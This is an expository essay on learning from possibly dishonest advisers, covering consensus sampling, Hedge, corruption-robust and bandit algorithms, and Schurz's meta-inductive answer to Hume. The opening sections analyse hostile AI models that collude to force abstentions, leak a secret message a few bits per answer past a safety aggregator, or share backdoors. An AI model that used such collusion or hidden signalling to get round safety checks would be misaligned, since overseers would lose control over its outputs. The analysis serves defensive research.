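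The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. If the risk is 0.01 each time and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting through 100 decisions without an unsafe output is 37%. Hostile models could also spread a secret message over several answers. With R = 10, they can in effect choose one of ten outputs that the safe models could have produced, or force an abstention, and a choice among 11 options can carry about 3.5 bits. The hidden number in the image test was 67 bits long, so the bound doesn't rule out leaking all of it over 20 answers.

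### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, a December 2025 follow-up, examines hostile models that collude. They can make the original algorithm abstain most of the time by assigning very low probabilities to good answers. In the paper's simulations, collusion raised abstention from 72% to 83%. The share of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model fell from 20% to 1.5%, though this measure counts every abstention as a failure.

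The follow-up's version, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. In the simulations with collusion, 68% of its answers came from safe models.

The change weakens the guarantee. The new risk bound is the old one plus the chance of R rejections times the risk of the answer the aggregator then has to give. That last risk can be as high as 1. In the example with an overlap of 0.2 and R = 10, the bound rises from 0.01 to about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.30 from picking a model at random. More attempts make the extra term small if the models overlap. If they barely overlap, the new version answers in the cases where the original would have abstained for safety. It suits users who need an answer every time and can tolerate a bad one, but not those facing an irreversible decision.

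### Counting sound advisers

Hedge needs no assumption about how many advisers are sound. It can pick out one honest adviser among 999,999 liars because the aggregator gets feedback on which advisers were wrong. Consensus sampling needs no feedback and can protect even the first decision, but it relies on the user being right about s, the number of sound advisers.

Overestimating the number of safe models can make the aggregator less safe than picking a model at random. Suppose two of the three models are hostile, the user sets s = 2, and both hostile models assign probability 1 to the same unsafe output. The two smallest probabilities for that output are then about 0 and 1, so each attempt returns it with probability one half. Within ten attempts, the aggregator returns it 99.9% of the time, whereas picking a model at random would return it about two thirds of the time. The theorem still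 holds, because the safest two models now include a hostile one, so their average risk is about one half.

Setting s = 1 would have kept the risk below 0.01 as long as the remaining model had a risk of 0.001. But it would also let a single hostile model force an abstention every time by assigning zero probability to everything the others produce.

Fake identities are therefore far more dangerous here than with Hedge. Models can also fail together without colluding. Kalai and colleagues expect models from different developers to fail more independently, and they expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and the same prompt often works on models from many developers.

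## What assuming nothing costs, and methods that do well either way

Most advisers don't give bad advice on purpose, either from the start or after a period of good advice. If their loss rates never change, assuming i.i.d. losses lets us prove a much smaller regret bound than any worst-case analysis can, and the gap grows with the number of rounds.

### What a gap is worth

Suppose the losses are i.i.d. and the best adviser's true loss rate is lower than everyone else's by at least Δ, called the gap. Chance can hide this gap for roughly (ln N)/Δ² rounds. Until then, following the wrong adviser adds about Δ to the regret per round. After that, the aggregator can identify the best adviser and adds almost no more regret. Its total regret therefore stays at about (ln N)/Δ, up to a constant, however many rounds follow.

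For ten advisers and a gap of 0.1, this is 23. Hedge's worst-case bound for ten advisers is 1,073 over a million rounds and 10,730 over a hundred million.

The i.i.d. assumption does little to reduce regret without the gap. In the coin-tossing game used to prove Hedge nearly optimal, the data were i.i.d. but every adviser was equally good, so regret still grew with √T. Small gaps don't help much either. With a gap of 0.002, (ln N)/Δ is 1,151, which is no better than the worst-case bound for a million rounds.

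### One rule, both rates

An aggregator can often get both guarantees from the same rule. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* studies Hedge with a decreasing learning rate of 2√(ln N/t) in round t. On every sequence, its regret is at most √(T ln N). If the losses are i.i.d. with gap Δ, its regret against the adviser with the lowest true loss rate is also at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ on average, and no rule can guarantee better than order (ln N)/Δ in this case. For ten advisers and a gap of 0.1, the i.i.d. bound is 342, which is smaller than the worst-case bound after about 51,000 rounds.

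Hedge with a fixed learning rate, chosen for the length of the game, does not adapt in this way. The table compares the two versions for ten advisers and a million rounds, in cases where one adviser never errs and the other nine lose the same amount every round.

| | Fixed rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret if the nine lose 1 per round | 537 | 1.8 |
| Regret if the nine lose 0.1 per round | 537 | 9 |
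| Bound for every sequence | 1,073 | 1,517 |

With a fixed learning rate of 0.0043, which suits a million rounds, each error cuts an adviser's weight by only 0.4%. The nine bad advisers must each make over 500 errors before their combined weight falls to half the total. They add about (ln N)/η to the aggregator's loss however quickly they make those errors, so a larger gap between them and the best adviser doesn't reduce that loss. The falling rate starts at about 3, which removes hopeless advisers within a few rounds, but its worst-case bound is 41% higher than the fixed rate's.

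With noisy losses, the proof treats the early and late rounds separately. In the first 8(ln N)/Δ² rounds, about 1,840 in the running example, noise may make another adviser look best, but the worst-case bound limits the regret to about 65. After that, the best adviser's lead after t rounds is very probably at least Δt/2. Multiplying this lead by the learning rate gives Δ√(t ln N), so each rival's weight is at most e^(−Δ√(t ln N)) times the best adviser's. The lead grows faster than the learning rate falls, and the rivals' shares of the weight shrink fast enough that their sum over infinitely many rounds is finite. By round 10,000, each rival has less than a millionth of the weight.

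Restarting Hedge in runs of doubling length also fails to adapt, because each restart discards what the aggregator has learned. With a falling learning rate, a similar bound holds even if the losses are not i.i.d., as long as the best adviser's lead over every other adviser is at least Δt at every round t from some point on.

### Near-copies of the best adviser

A small gap can make an easy problem look hard. Suppose adviser A is always right, and B copies A except in one round in 10,000, when B is wrong. The gap Δ is 0.0001 and N = 2, so (ln N)/Δ is about 6,900. Yet B never beats A, so B's first error shows which adviser is better. Over a million rounds B makes 100 errors, and Hedge with the falling rate has a total loss of about 47, because it still gives B nearly half the weight at the end.

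The Squint algorithm, which Koolen and colleagues analyse, does better here. Its regret R against an adviser is at most √(VK) + K, where V is the sum of the squared differences between the aggregator's loss and that adviser's, and K is of order ln N + ln ln T. Against A, every difference lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger and V is at most R. So R ≤ √(RK) + K, which implies R ≤ 2.62K. Koolen and colleagues say that such adaptivity typically worsens the worst-case bound only by a constant factor.

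### Opponents who may not exist

Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024), in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*, state the practical objection to worst-case methods. Following the leader fails badly on certain pathological sequences, but on more realistic ones its regret can be orders of magnitude below the worst-case rate, so someone who never meets an adversary might do better by simply following the leader.

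One method limits how much regret the protection adds, whatever the sequence. It works like a strategy for a skier who doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she rents until she has spent the price of a pair of skis and then buys, she never pays more than twice the cheaper option. Similarly, the aggregator follows the leader and tracks its regret so far, which never falls. When that regret reaches the worst-case method's bound, the aggregator switches to that method for good. Choosing the switching point at random reduces the factor from 2 to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, with at most 1 added to the total regret. No method can guarantee a factor below 1.43.

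Suppose following the leader would have a regret of 10 over a million rounds with ten advisers. The combined method's regret is then at most 17. On alternating losses, following the leader would have a regret of about 500,000, while the combined method's is at most about 1,700. Accepting up to 7 more regret in the first case to avoid nearly 500,000 in the second is worthwhile if the chance of meeting such a sequence is above about one in 70,000. Anyone whose advisers have something to gain should assume the chance is higher than that.

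The aggregator still can't guarantee the low figure in advance. *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption* (Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy, 2020) points out that a data-dependent bound is useful beforehand only to someone who already has a view on which data are likely.

### A few corrupted records

Many real cases lie between i.i.d. data and a full adversary. For example, a website may learn which advertisements to show from thousands of ordinary users and a few malicious ones. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) models such cases with i.i.d. losses and an adversary who alters the losses the aggregator sees. The aggregator suffers the true losses but learns only from the altered ones. The total corruption, C, is the largest change to any adviser's loss in each round, summed over all rounds.

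The best achievable regret is of order (ln N)/Δ + C. The proof is short when the aggregator knows the gap Δ. Let R be the true regret and S the share of weight that Hedge gives to inferior advisers, summed over all rounds.

1. On the altered losses, Hedge's regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηS.
2. The true regret is at most 2C higher.
3. Each unit of weight on an inferior adviser costs at least Δ on average, so S is at most R/Δ.
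4. So R ≤ (ln N)/η + 2C + ηR/Δ. Setting η = Δ/2 gives R ≤ 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C.

For ten advisers, a gap of 0.1 and 50 fully falsified rounds, the bound is 292 for a game of any length. Any such bound must depend partly on C. If one of two advisers is always right and the other always wrong, and an adversary hides this for C rounds, the aggregator makes C/2 mistakes on average in those rounds.

Hedge with a falling learning rate achieves the same order without knowing Δ or C, but only in the textbook version, which is a form of follow the regularized leader. The formula that Bayraktar and colleagues printed, which a sleeper can exploit, is a form of online mirror descent.

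Suppose two advisers have a gap of 0.1, and for the first 50 rounds the adversary reports a loss of 1 for the better one and 0 for the other. The better adviser then has 50 losses to make up at 0.1 per round. Under the textbook version, it draws level after about 500 more rounds, which adds up to 50 to the aggregator's regret. Mirror descent weights the false reports at the high learning rates of the opening rounds and the later honest reports at ever lower rates, so drawing level takes about 5,000 rounds and adds up to 500. In general, its regret is of order C/Δ instead of C. In the simulations by Amir and colleagues, mirror descent did better on clean data but much worse once there was any corruption.

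Corruption does less harm if the aggregator's regret is measured on the altered losses, as it would be if an adversary damaged the advice itself rather than the records of it. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) gives a bound of order R + √(CR), where R is now the regret without corruption. Ignoring constants, with R = 23 and C = 1,000 this is about 175, compared with 1,023 for R + C.

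### Between one distribution and all of them

Bilodeau and colleagues relax the i.i.d. assumption differently. In each round, an adversary may choose any distribution from a fixed set that the aggregator doesn't know. If the set contains one distribution, the data are i.i.d., and if it contains all of them, the adversary is unrestricted. What matters is the number of "effective" advisers, N₀, meaning those who could be the best under some distribution in the set. Every other adviser trails the best by at least Δ₀ in each round, on average. The best achievable regret is of order

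√(T ln N₀) + (ln N)/Δ₀.

The formula can be used to estimate the effect of a single dishonest adviser. Suppose 999 honest advisers have i.i.d. losses, the best of them leads by 0.1, and one saboteur may do anything. Only the saboteur and the best honest adviser can ever be the best, so N₀ is 2. Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the formula gives 833 + 69 = 902. It would give 69 without the saboteur and 2,628 if all thousand advisers were unrestricted. One saboteur is therefore enough to make the result grow with √T, but the other 998 honest advisers add little.

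Hedge with the usual falling learning rate is optimal at both extremes but not in between. The rate depends on the size of the original pool, so it is too high when only a few advisers remain in contention. The proof that Hedge is suboptimal in between applies only to pools of more than 10²³ advisers, though simulations by Bilodeau and colleagues support the claim. Their algorithm, Meta-CARE, is optimal throughout. It uses Hedge to combine two algorithms, treating each as an adviser. One is ordinary Hedge, and the other sets its learning rate by how widely the weight is currently spread across the original advisers.

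With infinitely many advisers, learning can be impossible without assumptions about the opponent. Thresholds, for example, are easy to learn from i.i.d. data but impossible to learn against the opponent who always picks midpoints. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) ask which restrictions on the opponent make learning possible again. In their setting, the opponent draws each question from a distribution in some permitted class but may choose the right answers freely.

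For thresholds, the test is how many times in a row the opponent can split the remaining advisers with questions that each have a non-negligible chance of coming up. Suppose no question can be more than ten times as likely as under a uniform draw. An interval with a 1% chance of containing the question must be at least 0.001 long, and the opponent can halve the range from 0 to 1 only about ten times before it gets shorter than that. Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that for thresholds and other linear rules, a single method succeeds against every class of distributions for which success is possible, without knowing the class. They do not look for the best regret rates, and their general procedures can take too much computation to be practical.

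### Losses without a ceiling

Hedge's bound is proportional to the largest possible loss, so it is nearly useless when enormous losses are possible but rare. In *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) instead assume a limit, θ, on the average squared loss. Their regret bound is of order √(θT ln N), and the aggregator need not know θ. Suppose an adviser's losses are normally at most £1,000, but in one round in a million it loses £1 million. For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the new bound is about £68,000, ignoring constant factors, compared with £34 million for Hedge's.

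Earlier methods also adapted to losses of unknown size, but their bounds included the largest loss that occurred, a term researchers had treated as minor. Moulin and colleagues show that with a thousand advisers and a million rounds, that loss can average more than 15,000 even when θ is 1, while √(θT ln N) is 2,628. Their algorithms avoid the problem by clipping or ignoring extreme losses when they update the weights.

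Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, allow even more extreme losses, requiring only that the average of some lower power, 1 + ε, be bounded. The best rate is then (θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln N)^(ε/(1+ε)), and one of their algorithms achieves it without knowing θ or ε. For ε = 1 this is the rate of Moulin and colleagues, but for ε = 0.5 regret grows with T^(2/3). The earlier algorithms do worse in this setting because a rare spike makes their later updates too cautious, even when they leave the spike itself out of the update.

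These bounds don't need the ceiling, but they again assume something about probability, namely that the limit on average losses holds in every round, given everything that has happened so far. An adviser who can cause a million-pound loss at will breaks that limit, and the aggregator is left with the £34 million bound.

### Where protection is still expensive

With bandit feedback, the aggregator has to keep checking advisers it has stopped following. Even on i.i.d. data, every inferior adviser adds about (ln T)/Δ to its regret. For ten advisers, a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million rounds, this adds up to about 1,240, compared with 23 under full feedback, ignoring constants. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) proves that the worst-case regret under bandit feedback is no lower even if one adviser is the best in every round, whereas with full feedback such an adviser can lower it.

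Combining both kinds of guarantee also costs more. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, prove that a rule whose regret is of order ln T on i.i.d. data cannot also keep its expected regret near √T against an adaptive adversary:

1. Give the aggregator one steady adviser and one that is slightly worse. To keep its regret near ln T, it can check the worse one only about ln T times.
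2. Divide the game into phases, each three times as long as the one before. The number of phases also grows with ln T, so at least one phase, however long, contains only a handful of checks.
3. At the start of that phase, the opponent makes the worse adviser the better one. A handful of checks has a fair chance of missing the change, and the aggregator then loses far more than √T.
4. If the aggregator does notice, the opponent reverses the change, so the aggregator can't profit from it.

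More frequent checks solve the problem. Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins showed in 2012 that one method can achieve both regret of order (ln T)² on i.i.d. data and worst-case regret near √T. At a million rounds, the extra logarithm is a factor of about 14. Auer and Chiang avoid it only by using a weaker measure, pseudo-regret, which compares the aggregator with the adviser that is best on average over all possible runs. Under this measure, runs in which the aggregator beats every adviser can make up for runs in which it misses the change.

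Even with full feedback, some guarantees are hard to combine. A hospital testing alternatives might insist on doing almost no worse than its standard treatment. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, note that methods built for both i.i.d. and adversarial data can still lose order √T against such a baseline. Their algorithm starts close to the baseline and moves away only as evidence against it builds up. This limits the regret against the baseline to order (ln T)², but multiplies both the worst-case rate and the gap rate by (ln T)², which is about 190 at a million rounds. The guarantee against adaptive opponents also requires that the effects of the game's history on average losses add up to at most order √T over the whole game. A sleeper that defects once the aggregator relies on it can easily exceed that limit.

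## Worst-case guarantees as an answer to Hume's problem of induction

Even when every adviser is honest, there is a philosophical reason to assume nothing about the future. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we have no good argument for expecting the future to resemble the past. We can't prove that it will by logic, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. We can't infer it from experience either, because "induction has worked so far, so it will go on working" is itself an induction. Schurz (2020), in *Metainduction*, repeats Wesley Salmon's point that such circular arguments are worthless, since they support the opposite policy just as well. Counter-induction, which expects patterns to reverse, has failed so far, so a person who reasons counter-inductively can conclude that it will now succeed.

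Worst-case bounds do not assume i.i.d. data. This matters for Hume's problem because an unchanging distribution is a precise way of saying that the future will resemble the past. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, rules out the i.i.d. assumption because it presumes a setting that is friendly to induction, and so can't be part of a general justification of induction.

### Reichenbach's attempt

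In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction will succeed if anything does, which is easier than showing that it will succeed. He compared induction to an operation that may not save a patient but is the only thing that could.

Reichenbach's rule expects observed frequencies to continue. If 60% of days so far have been wet, it predicts that 60% will be wet in the long run. He argued that if the frequency settles down, the rule's predictions will approach it, and if it never does, no method can succeed. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains why the second claim is false. Suppose it rains for one day, stays dry for two, rains for four, stays dry for eight and so on. The share of wet days swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but a clairvoyant, or anyone who spots the pattern, can predict every day correctly. Reichenbach replied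 that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's record and trust the clairvoyant's predictions, but he never worked out a rule that did this.

No rule that looks only at past events can be the best in every world. Schurz gives a short argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam:

1. Take any such rule, M.
2. Imagine a world where each event is the opposite of what M predicts.
3. Because M is a fixed rule, the events in that world follow a fixed sequence, and some other method predicts that sequence perfectly.
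4. In that world, the other method beats M.

The last step fails for a rule that can also see what other methods predict, because such a rule can start following the perfect method if it is available.

### Induction about methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz built his answer to Hume on this exception. He first presented the full argument in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008). The paper distinguishes object-induction, which projects past patterns in events into the future, from meta-induction, which relies on the track records of prediction methods. The methods are the advisers, and the meta-inductivist is the aggregator.

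1. Gather every accessible method, meaning every method whose predictions and record one can see. Astrologers and clairvoyants may join.
2. Predict a weighted average of what the methods predict, with weights that depend on their records.
3. By the regret theorem, the meta-inductivist's average loss is nearly as low as the best accessible method's in every possible world. With Hedge and a falling learning rate, the shortfall after n rounds is at most about 1.78√(ln N/n) for N methods.
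4. Meta-induction is therefore justified without any appeal to experience.
5. So far, object-induction has a better record than its rivals.
6. So meta-induction now recommends favouring object-induction.

Only the fifth step is empirical. The argument avoids Hume's circle because the reason for going by records is a theorem, not the past success of doing so.

For ten methods and 10,000 predictions, the shortfall is at most 0.027 per prediction. A finite-time bound matters because a purely long-run standard would justify every prediction for tomorrow equally. Sterkenburg points out that a rule can make any predictions at all for the first million rounds, switch to a good rule afterwards, and still be optimal in the long run.

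### Deceivers

Worlds that contain liars are the hardest test of the third step. Feldbacher-Escamilla (2019), in *Epistemic Engineering*, calls deceiving the "strongest weapon" of scepticism. Schurz's deceivers predict correctly until the meta-inductivist favours them, then incorrectly until it stops favouring them. His example is the stock market in a bubble, where the investments with the best records attract the most buyers and then fall. Unlike a sleeper, which defects once, a deceiver rebuilds its reputation by predicting correctly again as soon as it loses favour.

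Imitate-the-best, Schurz's name for following the leader, works if one method eventually takes the lead permanently. Deceivers prevent this. Suppose the pool contains ten of them and an honest weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. When the imitator follows a deceiver, that deceiver is wrong and loses the lead to another, which is then wrong in turn. Each deceiver errs on about a tenth of the days, while the imitator errs on nearly all of them. The honest forecast has the worst record in the pool, so the imitator soon stops using it.

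Two deceivers are enough to make the imitator wrong 52% of the time in the long run. They lose the lead to the forecast only when they have made as many errors as it has, so all three are wrong 20% of the time. The imitator follows a deceiver on 40% of days and is wrong on all of them. It follows the forecast on the other 60% and is wrong on a fifth of those, which adds another 12%.

Waiting for another adviser to take a clear lead before switching favourites doesn't help, because a deceiver who is the current favourite keeps predicting wrongly until then. Schurz states a general theorem that no rule following one favourite at a time can be optimal in every world.

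The simplest rule that works weights each method by the meta-inductivist's regret against it, which is how much better that method has done than the meta-inductivist. Methods that have done worse get no weight. The table applies this rule to two deceivers, A and B. The deceiver with the larger share of the weight is wrong, and if the shares are equal, A is wrong.

| Day | Regret against A, B so far | Shares of A, B | Wrong | Meta-inductivist's loss |
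|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0%, 100% | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 50%, 50% | A | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0%, 100% | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | A | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5, 1.5 | 25%, 75% | B | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.25, 1.25 | 50%, 50% | A | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.75, 1.75 | 30%, 70% | B | 0.7 |

On the second day the rule is as easy to deceive as imitate-the-best. But as the regrets grow, each new error shifts the shares less, and by day 1,000 the favoured deceiver's share is only 51.6%. Over the 1,000 days, each deceiver loses 500 and the meta-inductivist loses about 516, while imitate-the-best would have lost 1,000.

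No other scheme of deception can do much better. The proof follows the sum of the squares of all the positive regrets:

1. In each round, the regret against a method changes by the meta-inductivist's loss minus that method's loss.
2. The meta-inductivist's loss is at most the weighted average of the methods' losses. So if we multiply each change by its method's weight and add up the results, the total is zero or less.
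3. The weights are the positive regrets themselves, so the sum of squares can grow only by the squares of the changes. Each of these is at most 1, so the sum grows by at most N per round.
4. After T rounds the sum is at most NT, and no single regret can exceed √(NT).

A deceiver can't get around the second step, because each of its errors adds to the meta-inductivist's loss only in proportion to the deceiver's weight but counts in full against the deceiver's own record.

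With 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, the √(NT) bound allows an average regret of 0.32, while Hedge's allows 0.047. Schurz reports that, in simulations he ran with Paul Thorn, Hedge was better at avoiding large regrets, but the simpler rule did better on regular sequences because it drops failed methods at once.

Some other ways of using records fail even without deceivers. Suppose the meta-inductivist weights each method by its success rate, and one method is right 90% of the time while nine are right half the time. The good method holds only a sixth of the weight, however long the game lasts, and the meta-inductivist loses about 0.43 per round, compared with 0.1 for the good method.

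A forecaster who must answer yes or no cannot average the advisers' predictions. Choosing at random would restore the guarantee only if events are independent of the random choices, and Schurz rejects this condition because it excludes deceptive worlds. He proposes a team of meta-inductivists instead. If the weights favour rain by 70% to 30%, seven of ten members say "rain" and three say "dry". The team's average loss is then within 0.05 of the loss from averaging, even if a demon knows everything in advance, and members who share their gains all benefit. Sterkenburg finds it simpler and more general to let one forecaster state a probability.

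### Optimal but not reliable

Schurz accepts Hume's conclusion that nobody can show induction to be reliable. He claims only that meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, and in a chaotic world that may make it the "best of a bad lot". Sterkenburg considers this optimality a justification for belief, not merely a practical one, because it guarantees success wherever success is possible.

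"Possible" here means possible with the methods in the pool. Ortner says that regret bounds have less to do with learning or induction than with following whichever adviser is currently best. Someone has to develop good methods first. Schurz cites a 2010 computer tournament in which programs that learned from others easily beat those that learned alone, but did worse when they had only each other to copy.

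The theorem also makes its comparison with the records that methods actually built up, so it is a claim about ordinary regret. An adviser who works carefully only when trusted can still have a worse record than it would have had if trusted. And the theorem covers predictions, while much of science consists of finding and testing theories. Sterkenburg grants this but thinks prediction is general enough for the result to matter.

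### The no-free-lunch dispute

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict Schurz's result. For yes-or-no events and absolute loss, they imply that any two prediction methods have the same average loss over all possible sequences, provided neither can see the future. For example, across the eight possible three-day sequences of wet and dry days, predicting "same as yesterday" is right half the time on the second and third days, and so is predicting "the opposite of yesterday".

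Schurz replies that this average gives every sequence equal weight, which is itself a strong assumption. Under this uniform prior over sequences, the past contains no information about the future, so after 1,000 sunrises the chance of another is still one half. Under a uniform prior over frequencies, the chance is 1,001/1,002, by Laplace's rule of succession. Schurz doesn't endorse either prior, since his argument is meant to work without one.

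Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that the theorems concern only the uniform prior. He argues that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" under which method A generalises better than method B as there are under which B generalises better than A. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that counting all priors equally brings the uniform prior back at a higher level.

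His conclusion is right, but his example supports it only for a single event. He averages over all biases of a coin and gets a probability of 1/2 for heads. Over two tosses, though, the same average gives two heads a probability of 1/3, rather than the 1/4 given by a uniform prior over sequences. This average is Laplace's prior, which favors induction. Recovering the uniform prior requires averaging over all distributions over whole sequences, including those in which the tosses depend on each other.

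The theorems and the regret bound are compatible. As in the rain game, most sequences look like coin tosses and produce little regret, so the meta-inductivist's advantage comes from the few with a pattern that some method detects. The uniform prior gives these few sequences so little weight that they hardly affect the average, and in the infinite long run it gives them none. Schurz argues that we shouldn't ignore in advance the only worlds in which intelligent prediction could succeed.

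Over a finite run, the meta-inductivist accepts a small regret in exchange for this protection. Under absolute loss and the uniform prior, its average loss is no better than any other method's, so the case for it must rest on its small worst-case regret. Under quadratic loss, caution helps even with the uniform prior, because compromise forecasts have a lower average loss than extreme ones.

Wolpert also considers a meta-anti-inductivist, which prefers the methods with the worst records. For every prior under which meta-induction does well, there is another under which meta-anti-induction does equally well. Schurz agrees, but points out that a meta-inductivist with access to the meta-anti-inductivist's predictions can add that rule to its pool and follow it wherever it succeeds.

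### Pools that grow

Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimal rules don't exist for infinite pools in general. One example is the pool of thresholds, which an opponent defeats by always picking midpoints. Sterkenburg's version is harder to dismiss. Even if people can consider only finitely many methods at a time, they keep inventing new ones, so a rule optimal for the current list may not be optimal for the next.

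Schurz's reply, *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), extends the theorem to pools of methods that grow more slowly than exponentially. A new method needs a score for the rounds it missed, since those rounds may have been unusually hard or easy. Schurz gives it the meta-inductivist's past score, and the same bound then holds with N replaced by the current number of methods.

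If the pool contains n² methods after n rounds, the bound at round 10,000 is 0.076 and still falling. If the pool doubles every 100 rounds, the bound never drops below about 0.15. Schurz's lectures state the condition as the number of methods divided by eⁿ tending to zero, which would admit the second pool. For the bound to tend to zero, the logarithm of the number of methods must grow more slowly than n. People are unlikely to invent methods as fast as in the second pool, so the reply answers Sterkenburg's practical worry, but it doesn't cover every infinite pool.

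### Justified for now

The final step of Schurz's argument, from meta-induction to ordinary induction, has drawn different objections. Sterkenburg notes that a method can have the highest weight and still be outvoted. Suppose science has made ten fewer errors than each of 999 rivals over 1,000 predictions. Hedge with the usual falling learning rate then gives science only about 1% of the weight. If science has made 100 fewer errors, it gets practically all of the weight. The argument therefore works only if science has been far more successful than its rivals.

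Even then, Sterkenburg argues, meta-induction supports following science only "for now". If science began to fail tomorrow and astrology to succeed, meta-induction would switch to favouring astrology. He still considers this an important result, since the practical question is whether to trust science or its rivals today. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to justify general laws as well. He concludes that his method can support weakly lawlike generalisations, but that laws claimed to hold for all eternity need principles beyond predictive success.

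In *Crossing Levels*, Henderson (2023) doubts that the argument supports induction even for now. A coin toss may happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning, but that doesn't justify tossing coins. Likewise, induction isn't justified just because its predictions happen to match the meta-inductivist's. In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) replies that his argument needs only a much weaker link between induction and meta-induction than the one Henderson attacks. The dispute matters less to someone who only wants a prediction for tomorrow, because they can use meta-induction directly.

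### Which method is induction?

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, accepts all of the mathematics but disputes the claim about induction's track record. To check that record, we have to know which method is induction. Induction predicts sunrises very well and stock prices badly, and we can't define it as whatever method works.

Schurz and Thorn had suggested borrowing an answer from John Norton, who holds that there is no universal rule of induction and that each inductive inference depends on local facts. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory ignores track records, so the two approaches can disagree. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. Norton counts this as a good inference because a principle of crystallography supported it, but at the time the inference had no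 better track record than its rivals. Sterkenburg's answer seems better. He identifies induction with the scientific method, and one can record what scientists predicted without defining exactly what that method is.

Bakshi's other, more serious objection concerns methods, suggested by Nelson Goodman's work, that agree with induction up to some date and depart from it afterwards. These methods are abstract versions of sleepers. A Goodman method that will switch tomorrow has the same record as induction today, so a rule based only on past records gives no reason to prefer either one. Bakshi concludes that the argument doesn't support induction even for now. Schurz would exclude such methods from the pool because they are needlessly complex, but Bakshi answers that expecting simple methods to do better is itself an inductive assumption.

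In another reply, Schurz allows many Goodman methods. He cites a variant of Hedge that does nearly as well as any method that switches only rarely between a few basic ones. Suppose the basic methods are induction and its opposite, with exactly ten switches in 10,000 days. That gives about 5 × 10³³ possible schedules, yet Hedge's regret bound against all of them is only 623, or 0.06 per day. Only 0.2% of the schedules that have matched induction for the first 5,000 days switch on the next day, so the weighted prediction stays close to induction's.

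With no limit on switches, half of the matching schedules switch tomorrow, and the weighted prediction is 0.5. This is the uniform prior over sequences again. But the regret bound is then 0.59 per day, which is useless because some schedule is right every day in every possible world. A useful guarantee therefore requires restricting the pool, whatever one believes about nature. That answers part of Bakshi's objection, but it doesn't determine which restriction to choose. A small pool of only methods that switch tomorrow would have an equally good regret bound.
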